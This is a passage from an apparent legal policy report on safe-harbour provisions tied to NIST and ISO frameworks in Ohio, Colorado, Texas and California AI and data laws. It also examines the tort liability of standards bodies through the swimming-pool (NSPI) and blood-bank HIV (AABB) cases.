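NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024, with a new set of recommendations on how an organisation's leaders should govern cybersecurity. Ohio gives a business one year from the publication date to conform to a revision. The chain could therefore rely on its old programme if the theft happened in November 2024. If it happened in April 2025, the chain would need to have adopted version 2.0. (The legislature did not spell out whether the date of the breach or of the lawsuit counts, but the breach is the more natural reading.)

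A business that combines several frameworks has a year from the latest revision to comply. If the gyms also followed SP 800-171, which NIST revised in May 2024, they had until May 2025 to adopt both new texts. This spares a business from rewriting its programme twice in three months, but using more frameworks can also extend the deadline.

### Naming one edition or the latest

When a legislature names a fixed edition of a standard, it knows what it is approving and companies know what they have to follow. But the edition gets old, and the legislature has to pass another law to update the reference. Federal agencies accept this drawback when they make an outside standard binding by reference, because they have to name a particular edition.

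A law that names the latest version of a standard stays current without another vote, but it lets the standard's publisher change what companies must do to be protected. Courts in some states object when a legislature hands over its power in this way. The objection is weaker for a safe harbour than for a binding rule, since companies don't have to use a safe harbour. It still seems a concern with NIST, which takes instructions from the president.

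The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* ties a code of ethics for public agencies to a fixed edition of NIST's framework, the 2023 "AI RMF 1.0". The state's law for companies instead refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile.

Ohio's grace period looks like the best compromise of the three, because it keeps the reference current and gives companies time to adapt. Neither Colorado nor Texas included one. If NIST added 50 recommended actions to the Profile tomorrow, a Texas company's compliance could be in doubt the same day, although the law's wording, "substantially complies", allows some gaps.

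Changing a standard's title can also raise the question of whether a statute still covers it. Ohio's statute still refers to NIST's "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", a title NIST dropped with version 2.0. A court would probably treat the new document as a revision of the old one. The same question could arise in Texas if NIST replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the Profile's title, following the president's order of September 2026.

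### Colorado's defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It gave the NIST framework two roles. Companies using these systems needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the framework's latest version, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document. And any company the attorney general accused of a violation had a defence if it met two conditions:

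- It had discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review.
- It otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the law, or with one the attorney general had designated.

The defence did not apply to private claims, so it would not have affected a rejected job applicant's suit under existing discrimination law.

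It is also unclear what complying with the framework would have meant. NIST (2023) wrote that the framework's actions were not a checklist and that organisations could choose among its categories. The attorney general could have issued rules to settle this, but the law did not last long enough.

Colorado legislators first postponed the state's AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the law on constitutional grounds and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). A White House order of December 2025 had told the department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. On 27 April the court approved an agreement that temporarily barred the state attorney general from enforcing the law.

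Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when automated technology influences an important decision about them, and must let them correct wrong data and get a human review after a bad outcome. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the defence, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). In late October its rules were still in draft, and the federal case could delay enforcement.

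### A narrower defence in Texas

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) mainly prohibits deliberate misconduct, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it. A company cannot be found liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, state guidelines or an internal review process. Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the NIST Profile or another recognised framework.

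The law firm Jackson Walker reads the clause more broadly in *Texas 89th Legislature*, treating compliance with the Profile as a defence in its own right. The statute's grammar favours the narrower reading, under which a company that followed the Profile but learned of its violation from a newspaper would not have this defence.

On either reading, the clause gives companies only a modest reason to adopt the Profile. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the repair in that time. Most of the prohibitions also require intent, and a company is unlikely to learn of its own intentional violation from an internal review. The defence may be most useful for violations that cannot be fixed, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

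### If NIST removed the section on bias

The White House has told NIST to remove several topics from its AI framework. Suppose NIST interpreted this broadly and deleted the section on fairness and harmful bias, which covers problems such as unrepresentative data. Suppose also that a lender had been testing its loan software for bias because of that section.

If a state's safe harbour named version 1.0, the lender would have to keep testing to stay protected. If it named the latest version, the lender could stop as soon as NIST published the revision. The shorter version would not forbid further testing, but the lender would get no legal credit for it. A grace period like Ohio's would make no difference, because it only helps companies that have to add precautions.

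Colorado's repealed law was meant to prevent discrimination, yet it would have tied a defence to a NIST framework that no longer dealt with discrimination. The damage would have been limited, since the lender would still have had to find and fix the violation and also follow ISO/IEC 42001. But Colorado required only the alternatives to the named frameworks to be as strict as the law itself. Legislators who want to name the latest NIST text could apply that test to NIST too.

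A revision of the framework might change nothing in Texas at first, because the defence in state law depends on the Profile, which NIST might leave unchanged.

In every state, the lender could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The revision would change which practices qualify for the safe harbour, but rejecting people because of their race would remain illegal.

### California's private verifiers

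California's SB 813 began as a much stronger safe harbour. Under the early version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. Each organisation would have written its own plan for reducing risks, subject to the state's minimum requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer had used reasonable care.

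Private certifiers could have revised their requirements much faster than an ISO committee or a legislature. Their ability to adjust as technology and risks changed was a large part of the appeal for Fathom, the bill's sponsor. However, developers would have paid for certification and could have looked for the most lenient certifier. The main protection against this would have been the attorney general's power to refuse renewal, which would have worked only if somebody noticed that a certifier was too lenient.

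Legislators dropped the presumption, which is missing from the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a January analysis of the bill. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed the bill at the time. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Under a later version described by the California Assembly, a state commission would have written both minimum and advanced standards for audits, but legislators dropped that too.

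Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after senators approved it 37 to 0. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an existing state agency will choose qualified auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The auditors propose their own tests and methods. The agency identifies existing standards and regularly revises its criteria as technology and best practice change. It also consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

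Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If one does and somebody later sues over harm from its AI, the audit's adherence to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Most courts already treat compliance with standards in much the same way, but this rule makes it harder for a judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant. A claimant could presumably respond by citing any faults the auditor found.

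A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law after 1 January 2029 to register. Newsom also moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

### The case for and against protection

A safe harbour could persuade companies to commit to voluntary safety standards. Makers of driverless cars have so far not done so publicly. States can instead compel companies to act, as Illinois will from 2028 by requiring large developers of advanced models to undergo yearly outside audits, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026).

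Businesses also value predictability. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt to the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The request is fair and matches what Ohio gives companies when a framework changes. But a safe harbour is only as predictable as the standard behind it, and a company can't be sure that it complies with a NIST framework that sets no acceptable level of risk.

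The same vagueness encourages companies to comply only on paper. A company can write policies for all four of the framework's functions and still release a harmful product. Colorado's requirement to find and fix the violation addressed this well, because it rewarded results as well as documents.

If following the latest edition of a standard defeats a lawsuit, companies have a reason to oppose new requirements they might fail to meet and to support deletions. They may also ask legislators for stronger protection. One set of proposed amendments published by the Colorado General Assembly would have replaced the law's rebuttable presumption with a rule that complying developers "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care. Under that rule, the attorney general could not have argued that a developer had complied and still been careless.

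The most serious objection is that these defences can leave victims uncompensated. If the gym chain in Columbus took reasonable care, its members would probably lose a negligence case anyway. So apart from saving legal costs, Ohio's defence changes the outcome mainly when a jury would have found the chain careless despite its compliance. In that case, if 10,000 members each lost $300, they would bear $3 million of losses that the chain would otherwise have paid. Colorado and Texas avoided this by limiting their defences to cases brought by the state, but that also made the defences less valuable to companies. Connecticut's 2021 data-breach law is a compromise that protects complying businesses only from punitive damages. That seems the better model for AI while the standards are untested, since victims can still recover their losses.

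There is a little evidence from Colorado that companies respond to such promises. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the state's defence shaped many compliance budgets, even though it never took effect. This is the firm's impression of its market, and spending on compliance does not necessarily prevent discrimination. The Texas law has been in force for less than a year, and California has not yet published the criteria for its verifiers.

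Ohio's law is the only one of the four old enough to test properly. Researchers could compare businesses in Ohio with those in states that had no safe harbour, looking at how often they adopted the listed frameworks, suffered breaches and compensated victims. The results would apply only partly to AI, because a business usually knows which records thieves took, whereas an applicant rejected by biased software may never find out they had a reason to sue.

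## Swimming pools: when the standards body itself is sued

The safe harbours in state law protect companies that follow a standard, but not the organisation that wrote it. In 1991 a 16-year-old broke his neck diving into a swimming pool. A jury in Washington State later held the trade association that wrote the pool industry's standards responsible for 60% of his $11 million in damages. Most courts have rejected similar claims, including several against the same association. A standards body's risk therefore depends heavily on where the injured person sues and what the body knew.

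### The warning of 1974

The National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI) represented companies that made and sold swimming pools and their equipment, and had published voluntary safety standards since 1959. One standard set minimum dimensions for a common residential design, the Type II pool. The water had to be at least 7 feet 6 inches deep at the deepest point, with at least 22 feet between the wall at the deep end and the top of the slope leading up to the shallow end. NSPI allowed these pools to have a jump board, a kind of diving board.

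In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (2000), the appeal decision in the teenager's case, Judge Schultheis set out what NSPI knew about the danger. By 1971 lawyers were asking who had written the standards and whether the authors cared more about safety or selling pools. An NSPI official, Merle Dowd, predicted at the association's convention that once the stakes were high enough, "they're going to want to look at the standards makers". The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission also complained that NSPI had not based the standards on safety tests.

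In 1973 NSPI hired a research firm, Arthur D. Little, to study diving. The firm reported in June 1974 that in a pool of any practical depth, the water would not reliably slow a diver enough to prevent a dangerous impact with the bottom. Young, tall, athletic men were at particular risk.

NSPI's standards committee wanted more tests. In October a subcommittee reasoned that because very few divers were getting hurt, divers must be using their hands and arms to steer upwards as they entered the water. NSPI kept the standard and published a brochure that taught people to "steer up".

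The low number of injuries was evidence that most dives were safe, but the subcommittee could learn little from it about what would happen to a tall, heavy diver who failed to steer. A 1981 study found the combination of board and pool unsafe, and in 1982 a consulting engineer advised NSPI to ban jump boards from Type II pools. At about the same time, NSPI told consumers that fewer than 5% of diving accidents happened at the deep end and that training was the solution. The minimum dimensions varied only slightly across the five editions from 1961 to 1987.

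Shawn Meneely was visiting a friend when he ran along a jump board, hopped on the end and dived. He drew in his arms and legs before he entered the water, and his head hit the sloping pool floor. The injury paralysed him from the neck down. He sued the pool's owner, several companies and NSPI, but by the time of the trial he had agreed to drop all the claims except the one against NSPI. NSPI's share of the damages was $6.6 million, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in August 2000.

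The evidence linking the standard to this pool was imperfect. The contractor who dug the pool in 1965 had not used NSPI's specifications, and the pool's slope was steeper than the standard allowed, but Meneely's experts testified that it was practically the same as a Type II pool at the point where he hit his head. The evidence linking the standard to the diving board was stronger, because the manufacturer had labeled the board for Type II pools and cited NSPI's specifications on the label.

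The law professor Heidt (2010) reports in *Damned for Their Judgment* that NSPI filed for bankruptcy after the judgment, emerged briefly in March 2000 and filed again that summer. By autumn 2002 it faced more than $50 million in damages. Liability policies for associations commonly exclude bodily injury, the main risk of a flawed diving standard. In 2004 NSPI emerged from bankruptcy as the Association of Pool and Spa Professionals and created a separate organisation to develop standards.

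A new edition of the standard for residential in-ground pools came out in 2003, during the second bankruptcy. Heidt cites it for the depth and slope of Type II pools, so the standard seems to have kept that category after the verdict. He does not describe what changed, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits made the pools any safer.

### How volunteering creates a duty

American law generally does not require people to help a stranger in danger. But somebody who volunteers to help must use reasonable care, and sometimes owes that care to a person they never dealt with. The best-known version of this rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts can choose to adopt.

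Heidt illustrates the rule with a case about a cat that had bitten a man's wife. A volunteer promised the husband to keep the cat confined until they knew whether it had rabies. The cat escaped, so the wife had to undergo painful treatment as a precaution. The volunteer was liable to her despite having made the promise to her husband.

Under section 324A, a claimant must establish that the defendant:

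- undertook a service for somebody else, whether or not for payment
- should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third person
- failed to take reasonable care, which caused that person physical harm

In the pool case, NSPI's service was writing standards for manufacturers, and the third person was the diver. The claimant must also prove at least one of three things: the defendant's carelessness increased the risk, the defendant took over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or the harm resulted from somebody's reliance on the service.

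In *Meyers v. Donnatacci*, an earlier case against NSPI, the New Jersey judge Boyle (1987) rejected all three conditions. The table lists his reasons beside the arguments that Meneely's facts would support.

| Condition | Argument for a duty in Meneely's case | Boyle's reasons against a duty in *Meyers* |
|---|---|---|
| Increased risk | NSPI's approval encouraged companies to combine a dangerous board with a shallow pool | The danger of diving into shallow water existed whatever NSPI did |
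| Duty taken over | Manufacturers owed divers a safe product and left the dimensions to NSPI | NSPI gave its members a forum and never took over their duties |
| Reliance | The board's manufacturer put NSPI's specification on the label and said it relied on the standards | Members knew the standards were only a voluntary consensus, so they had no good reason to rely on them |

The Washington appeal court applied the state's own rule on voluntary rescue, which is similar to section 324A, so it did not have to decide whether section 324A applied. Under the state's rule, the state could be liable for an official who knew of an avalanche risk to some cabins but told the owners' estate agent that there was no danger. The court held that NSPI had likewise taken on a duty to warn divers by issuing standards that the industry relied on.

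A standards body that owes a duty of care is liable only if it was careless and its carelessness caused the injury. The judge decides whether the duty exists, and the jury then decides the other two questions. The judge's decision matters a great deal in practice, because a body that loses on duty may settle rather than face a jury.

### Why courts disagree

Verbruggen compares many of the American decisions. Bexis, a blogger who favours the defence side in product cases, describes several more recent ones.

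| Case | Accident | Standards body | Duty? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beasock* (New York, 1985) | A man died inflating a truck tyre on a rim of the wrong size | Tire and Rim Association | No | It neither required nor monitored use of its standards |
| *Howard* (New York, 1986) | Dive into an above-ground pool | NSPI | No | It had no authority over the manufacturer |
| *Meyers* (New Jersey, 1987) | Dive into the shallow end | NSPI | No | It had no control over members, and the injury was not foreseeable |
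| *King* (Alabama, 1990) | Dive from a board | NSPI | Yes | It chose to write safety standards with consumers in mind |
| *Meneely* (Washington, 2000) | Dive from a jump board | NSPI | Yes | Manufacturers relied on a standard that it knew was dangerous |
| *Lockman* (federal courts in Georgia, 2010) | Swimming pool injury | NSPI | No | It could not enforce the standard, and there was too little proof of reliance |
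| *DeLong* (federal court applying Florida law, 2020) | Furniture tipped over, killing someone | A furniture association and the standards body ASTM | No | The manufacturer was mainly responsible |

Courts that reject a duty usually stress the standards body's lack of control. Boyle noted that NSPI's members could join and remain without following its standards, and that the worst it could do to a member was expel it. On this view, it would be unfair to hold NSPI responsible for a pool it could not have stopped anyone from building.

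Verbruggen objects that companies routinely follow standards without any formal obligation. The Washington court similarly found that members followed the standard "out of economic imperative", because a manufacturer that declared its own board unsuitable for Type II pools would have lost sales to competitors. Several building codes had also adopted NSPI's standards in whole or in part. This seems a more realistic view of power, since a committee can shape a market even if it cannot discipline companies.

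Reliance is a better test in principle because it connects the standard to the injury, but it is hard to prove. Heidt points out that a builder loses nothing by testifying that he merely followed the standard, and doing so shifts blame from himself. The label on Meneely's diving board is more convincing than such testimony because the manufacturer printed it long before anyone was hurt.

Control can't fully explain the decisions about NSPI, because NSPI had no formal power over its members even in the cases it lost. Part of the explanation is what each claimant said NSPI had done wrong. Richard Meyers said that NSPI should have done more to warn people about shallow water, but he did not argue that its standards were mistaken. The claimants in *King* and *Meneely* blamed a standard that expressly allowed a diving board on a particular kind of pool.

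This also helps explain why two courts read the Arthur D. Little report differently. Boyle called it technical and inconclusive, and found nothing in it that made Meyers's injury foreseeable. Schultheis treated it as notice of a grave risk. The report was about diving boards, so it was much more relevant to Meneely's accident than to Meyers's dive into the shallow end.

Some of the disagreement remains. In 2008 a federal court in Alaska found that an association had a duty over its standard for window blinds, whose cords can strangle small children. The court thought the association's control over the wording of the warning was enough, even though it did not control the blinds. Two years later, the court in *Lockman* found that NSPI had no duty, although its knowledge of diving injuries was by then on the public record.

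Overall, standards bodies usually win. Verbruggen found that courts had dismissed most of the American claims before trial, and that only two of the cases he reviewed had ended in damages. The other was against an association of blood banks. (Heidt mentions a further case, in which an Oregon school sports association was liable to a paralysed player because it had allowed live tackling at early football practices.)

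Heidt predicted in 2010 that *King* and *Meneely* could begin an era of increasing liability. The later decisions that Bexis describes point the other way. They include *DeLong* and rulings that rejected claims against a hospital accreditation body in 2020 and a cosmetics trade association in 2021. However, Bexis is partisan and does not mention *King* or *Meneely*.

### The injured diver and the drowned swimmer

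Heidt's main objection to these lawsuits is that a safety standard has to balance one danger against another. A deeper pool with a gentler slope protects people who dive from the board, but Heidt argues that it increases the risk of drowning for everyone who uses the pool. The jury sees a paralysed teenager in the courtroom, but nobody can identify the children who would have drowned in deeper water.

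A later jury could hear from the family of a drowned child and decide that the standard made pools too deep. NSPI would then be negligent whichever depth it chose. Heidt considers this much worse than ordinary disagreement between juries, because no standard could satisfy both.

He also worries about hindsight. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes had been. People who did not know what had happened rated the outcomes at 33.8%, while people who knew that the outcomes had occurred rated them at 57.2%. Judges can tell jurors to ignore what they know about the accident, but there is little reason to expect that jurors can do so.

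Heidt would prefer courts to find no duty at all. Failing that, he proposes a *qualified privilege*, under which a standards body would be liable only if it acted in bad faith. A judge could dismiss a claim at the outset if the injured person did not allege bad faith, or before trial if the documents did not support the allegation. An unexplained failure to follow normal drafting procedures would count against the body, while a record that it had weighed the alternatives and chosen deliberately would count in its favour.

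The argument about drowning is good in general, but it fits Meneely's case poorly. NSPI could have withdrawn its approval of jump boards on Type II pools, as the engineer recommended in 1982, or warned owners directly. Neither step would have required deeper pools or increased the risk of drowning. When the subcommittee kept the standard in 1974, its recorded reasons were the small number of injuries and divers' ability to steer, not the risk of drowning.

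Heidt supports his case by saying that, according to expert testimony, a Type II pool would need to be more than 22 feet deep to remove the risk completely. The court attributed the 22-foot figure to NSPI's own consumer bulletin, in which NSPI used it to argue against longer and deeper pools.

NSPI would probably have won under Heidt's privilege, because it followed an established procedure. It commissioned research, discussed the results and chose a brochure over a ban. This result is uncomfortable because a committee can follow every procedure and still leave people exposed to a danger its own consultants described.

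### The case for liability

The people who write standards can greatly affect strangers' safety without answering to them. NSPI published the pool industry's only comprehensive safety standards. Its members earned money from the products those standards allowed, and voters could not remove its committee. Heidt concedes that standards bodies have a lasting incentive to give too much weight to business interests and that most also lobby for their industries.

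Verbruggen sees liability as a way to make standards bodies use current science, review their standards and listen to outsiders. Heidt answers that injured people can already sue builders and sellers, which puts some indirect pressure on the committee. But those companies may be small, insolvent or barely insured, and they may reasonably have believed that the national experts knew more about safe depths than they did.

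Two trade groups told the Washington court that liability would discourage associations from doing research, which could make products less safe. Schultheis replied that the decision was narrow. NSPI was liable because it had known, or should have known, that a particular combination was dangerous, but had neither changed the standard nor warned consumers.

That reply addresses the fear of unlimited liability better than the fear about research. The most damaging evidence against NSPI was a study it had commissioned. An association that had never commissioned such a study would have been harder to sue, although the court's words "should have known" leave some room to hold it responsible for deliberate ignorance.

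A rule that also rewarded openness would reduce this problem. In Boyle's account, a committee withheld the 1974 report because it thought the report raised more questions than it answered, and the public could not get a copy until November 1980. If NSPI had published the report at once with its reasons for keeping the standard, manufacturers and pool owners could have judged the danger for themselves. Courts could protect bodies that publish such evidence and still hold them liable for failing to disclose a serious danger they know about.

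### What committees are told to do

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes standards for equipment such as boilers and trains its volunteers to avoid lawsuits over those standards. It points out that courts have mostly imposed liability on trade associations, which differ from ASME, but warns that "a resourceful plaintiff" would cite those cases anyway.

ASME advises committee members to weigh all views carefully, use their best professional judgement and keep an objective, documented technical basis for every standard. It also warns them against delay, citing *Meneely* and the blood-bank litigation. Committees should use new technology and streamline their procedures so that safety improvements reach the standard sooner.

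This is sensible advice, and the first part could have helped NSPI. A committee that had to document a technical basis in October 1974 would have noticed that it had no test showing that divers reliably steered upwards. But records can also be used in court. The subcommittee's written reasoning became part of Meneely's case, so a cautious member might conclude that writing less down is safer.

The advice could slow revision, because weighing every view and documenting every decision takes time, or speed it up through streamlining. Heidt expects liability itself to have both effects. A standards body may rush to adopt a precaution because it fears being sued for omitting it, or hesitate because claimants can present the new edition as an admission that the old one was inadequate.

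Fear of liability could also make standards vaguer, although ASME does not recommend this. A jury can decide that 7 feet 6 inches is too shallow, but it has much less to criticise in a standard that calls for "adequate depth". An AI committee could avoid naming a pass mark for the same reason.

There is no good evidence on which of these effects is strongest. ASME's training material includes no results, and Heidt argues from incentives without comparing how quickly bodies revised their standards before and after the lawsuits. In NSPI's case, an engineer who had helped write its standards testified that lawsuits by injured divers had made people in the industry focus on safety by 1971, and NSPI commissioned its study two years later. Legal pressure may therefore have helped prompt the study, but it did not lead to a significant revision of the standards.

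Courts have at least given committees a reason to keep revising. After a fire destroyed a New Orleans warehouse, an insurer tried to recover more than $27 million from the National Fire Protection Association. In 1999, a federal court found that the association owed no duty. According to Verbruggen, the court added that the association would not have been careless even if it had owed one, because there was no evidence that it should have known of the alleged danger and it regularly revised its standards to include lessons from major fires.

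### Private AI standards bodies

Suppose a private body publishes a test of whether chatbots recognise suicidal messages. A year later, researchers send its committee a study showing that the test misses most of the expressions teenagers use. The committee leaves the test unchanged, a developer relies on it, and a teenager comes to harm after the developer's chatbot fails to recognise his messages. His family would have an argument close to Meneely's, because the committee knew that a specific part of its standard was inadequate. A court that required proof that the body controlled the developer would probably still reject the claim.

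The family's case would be much weaker if nobody had studied teenagers' messages yet. Even the Washington court based its decision on a danger that NSPI knew or should have known about. A committee therefore takes less legal risk by publishing an early standard from thin evidence than by leaving it unchanged once better evidence is available.

Many harms from AI, such as unfair rejection by hiring software, would fall outside section 324A, which covers only physical harm. Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 also leave so much to the company's discretion that a claimant would struggle to prove that different wording would have prevented an injury.

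Organisations that approve particular products face a greater risk of liability than those that only write standards. In *Hempstead* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a worker after Underwriters' Laboratories (now UL) had tested that model and approved it under its own standards. A federal court held that UL could be liable. Heidt accepts that certifiers differ from standards committees, because certifiers have examined a specific product or model and its builder is more likely to stop checking for itself. The private auditors that California plans to recognise may be closer to UL's position than to NSPI's, since they will assess a particular developer's AI.

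None of the cases that Heidt, Verbruggen and Bexis collected concerns an AI standard. But they wrote in 2010, 2018 and 2022, when few AI safety standards existed, so their surveys can't rule out a more recent lawsuit over one.

### Public agencies and European bodies

As a federal agency, NIST has a legal protection that private committees lack. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the US government but excludes those based on a *discretionary function*, which broadly means a decision that involves judgement about policy, such as how much safety is enough or which risks deserve attention. Heidt notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission can therefore set a product standard without fearing that a jury will find it negligent.

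If NIST removed its advice to test medical AI on different groups of patients, and a clinic then stopped testing and missed a woman's heart attack, she would probably have no claim against NIST. A private body that made the same change despite evidence of danger might have to defend it in court. Heidt uses this contrast to argue for protecting private bodies from liability too. The difference is partly justified because public agencies are subject to government oversight and elected officials can change their policies, but neither helps the patient pay for her treatment.

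European standards bodies have faced very few claims. CEN and CENELEC are private non-profit associations under Belgian law, so Belgian courts would judge an injured person's claim under Belgian fault rules. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive does not cover them because they do not make or sell products. Verbruggen found only one French claim over an inadequate standard. A manufacturer whose concrete paving had cracked in a severe winter sued AFNOR, the national standards body. The court rejected the claim in 1993, partly because AFNOR had amended the standard once it learned of the problem.

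Despite the lack of cases, these bodies have taken steps that limit what they might have to pay but don't make any standard safer. Several have bought liability insurance, and the Dutch body, NEN, requires customers who commission its services to cover claims by third parties. The British body, BSI, once seemed to accept in its rules that it owed a duty of care to people who relied on its standards, but the version Verbruggen consulted no longer included this.

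European standards bodies can also be held liable for being too strict. The German gas and water association DVGW introduced a test that exposed copper pipe fittings to water at 110°C for 3,000 hours. An Italian manufacturer, Fra.bo, lost its certificate and sued. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that the rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW, because in practice companies needed its certificate to sell fittings in Germany. A German court then found DVGW liable for breach of contract. The association had produced no risk analysis for the test and could not explain its 3,000-hour length.

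An AI standards committee that chose a demanding accuracy threshold without much evidence could face a similar challenge from a company that failed to meet it. The company's case would be weaker than Fra.bo's if it could prove compliance with the AI Act without following the standard, as the law allows, but stronger if the authorities accepted only the standard in practice.

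## Blood banks and HIV: guidance under uncertain evidence

The pool institute NSPI received its consultants' report on diving 17 years before Shawn Meneely was hurt. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), the other standards body that had to pay damages according to Verbruggen, had far less time to act on evidence of a risk. Evidence that transfusions could spread AIDS began to appear in 1982. In January 1983, government scientists urged blood banks to screen donations with an indirect test, but the AABB advised against it. A direct test for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, became available 26 months later.

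Two patients who caught HIV from transfusions in 1984 sued the AABB over its advice. New Jersey's highest court upheld an award of $405,000 to one of them in 1996. Three years later, a California appeal court ruled that the AABB had owed the other no duty of care.

### What the AABB knew at each date

The AABB had much more control over its members than NSPI did. It inspected and accredited blood banks every year, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own. In the early 1980s its centres collected about half of the country's blood. The director of one New Jersey blood bank called the AABB's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center", according to Justice Pollock (1996) in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*.

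| Date | New evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 1982 | Three men with haemophilia have AIDS but belong to no known risk group. All used a clotting product made from pooled plasma. | Federal health officials brief the blood organisations |
| December 1982 | An infant falls ill after transfusions, including one from a donor who later developed AIDS | An AABB committee chairman privately calls spread by blood his best guess |
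| January 1983 | The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reports six transfusion cases | The AABB recommends asking donors about symptoms, but not routine laboratory screening |
| January 1984 | A leading medical journal documents 18 transfusion cases | The AABB still does not recommend a screening test |
| April 1984 | Researchers have isolated the virus and developed a test for it | The government expects the test to be ready in six months |
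| March 1985 | The direct test, called ELISA, wins federal approval | Blood banks can screen for HIV itself |

Joseph Bove, who chaired the AABB's committee on diseases spread by transfusion, was more worried in private than in public. At a CDC meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983, he said he was unconvinced that blood could transmit AIDS. In an internal report the same month, he wrote that he had "little doubt" more transfusion cases would appear. He thought the AABB could at most "buy time" before it had to screen out high-risk donors.

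Bove also worried that the public or "legal authorities" would interpret the AABB's actions as an admission that blood could spread AIDS. Pollock adds that the AABB's closed meetings on the indirect test covered its possible liability as well as the safety of blood. This is unusually direct evidence that a standards body considered lawsuits while deciding on its guidance. It does not prove that the AABB rejected the test to avoid lawsuits, since Bove was writing about what the AABB would seem to admit, and he also insisted that it do whatever was medically correct.

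In June 1983 the AABB and two other blood organisations put the risk at about one AIDS case per million patients transfused. About 3 million Americans received transfusions each year, so this implied three cases a year. Doctors diagnosed 28 in 1983. Far more people had been infected than diagnosed, because they could carry the virus for years before they fell ill.

*HIV And The Blood Supply* (1995), an Institute of Medicine committee's review of these decisions, criticises the blood banks for keeping the estimate all year while evidence against it grew. The people who estimated the risk would also have to act on it, and the committee concluded that they had chosen a figure low enough to justify doing little.

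### The hepatitis test

A *surrogate test* detects something that often accompanies a disease, rather than the disease itself. The CDC's scientists favoured a test for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus, because hepatitis B spread in the same ways as AIDS and among the same groups. Thomas Spira, a CDC immunologist, found these antibodies in 88% of the gay men with AIDS he tested and in all the patients who injected drugs. The CDC expected about 5% of healthy people outside the risk groups to test positive too, and blood banks would have had to reject their donations.

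Opponents cited studies suggesting that the core test would catch only 25% to 40% of donors with AIDS. Herbert Perkins, an AABB board member who ran a San Francisco blood bank, compared results across the city. Positive tests were more closely related to donors' ethnic origin than to their sexual orientation, and were common in areas with many Chinese residents but few AIDS cases. He concluded that the test would not work.

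His study gave good reason to expect many false alarms, but it could not establish how many infected donors the test would miss. The Institute of Medicine points out that the sceptics had measured antibodies in groups where most people did not have HIV. The CDC's scientists claimed that the test would detect 90% of donors with AIDS, but the Institute's committee could find no published account of the patients or methods behind that figure. In early 1985, when the direct test was almost ready, the CDC published a well-designed study that found the antibodies in 62% of donors linked to transfusion cases.

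Some blood banks acted sooner. In July 1983 Stanford University's blood bank began testing for an imbalance of white blood cells that was common in AIDS patients. Over two years it screened 33,831 donations, discarded 586 and kept samples from those donors. Later HIV tests found that about 11 of the 586 were infected. Stanford threw away about 52 uninfected donations for each infected one, but it also caught at least one infected donation for every 3,100 or so screened, in a region with many AIDS cases. Hospitals usually divide a donation among three patients, so the test may have protected 33 people. Most blood banks lacked the equipment for this test, but the core test was simpler.

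### Why the AABB declined

Cost was one reason. Estimates for the core test ranged from about $3 to $12 per donation of whole blood. With about 13 million donations a year, national screening would have cost roughly $40 million to $160 million annually, plus the cost of replacing rejected donors. In January 1983 only one company sold the test kits.

The AABB also feared shortages, which can kill patients too. If 6% of donors tested positive, as in Perkins's study, blood banks would lose about 780,000 donations a year. They would also have to tell healthy people that their blood was unacceptable because of a test linked to a deadly disease, but that they probably did not have the disease.

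Another objection was that people who suspected they had AIDS might donate blood to get tested, and the core test would miss some of them. This danger was real, but the government might have addressed it as it did when ELISA arrived, by setting up separate sites where people could be tested without donating.

Few authorities disagreed with the AABB at the time. No federal agency recommended the core test for AIDS before 1985, and an expert witness who testified against the AABB conceded that no other country required it. But the agencies' agreement is weaker support for the AABB's position than it seems, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied heavily on an advisory committee that Bove chaired and that included blood industry representatives.

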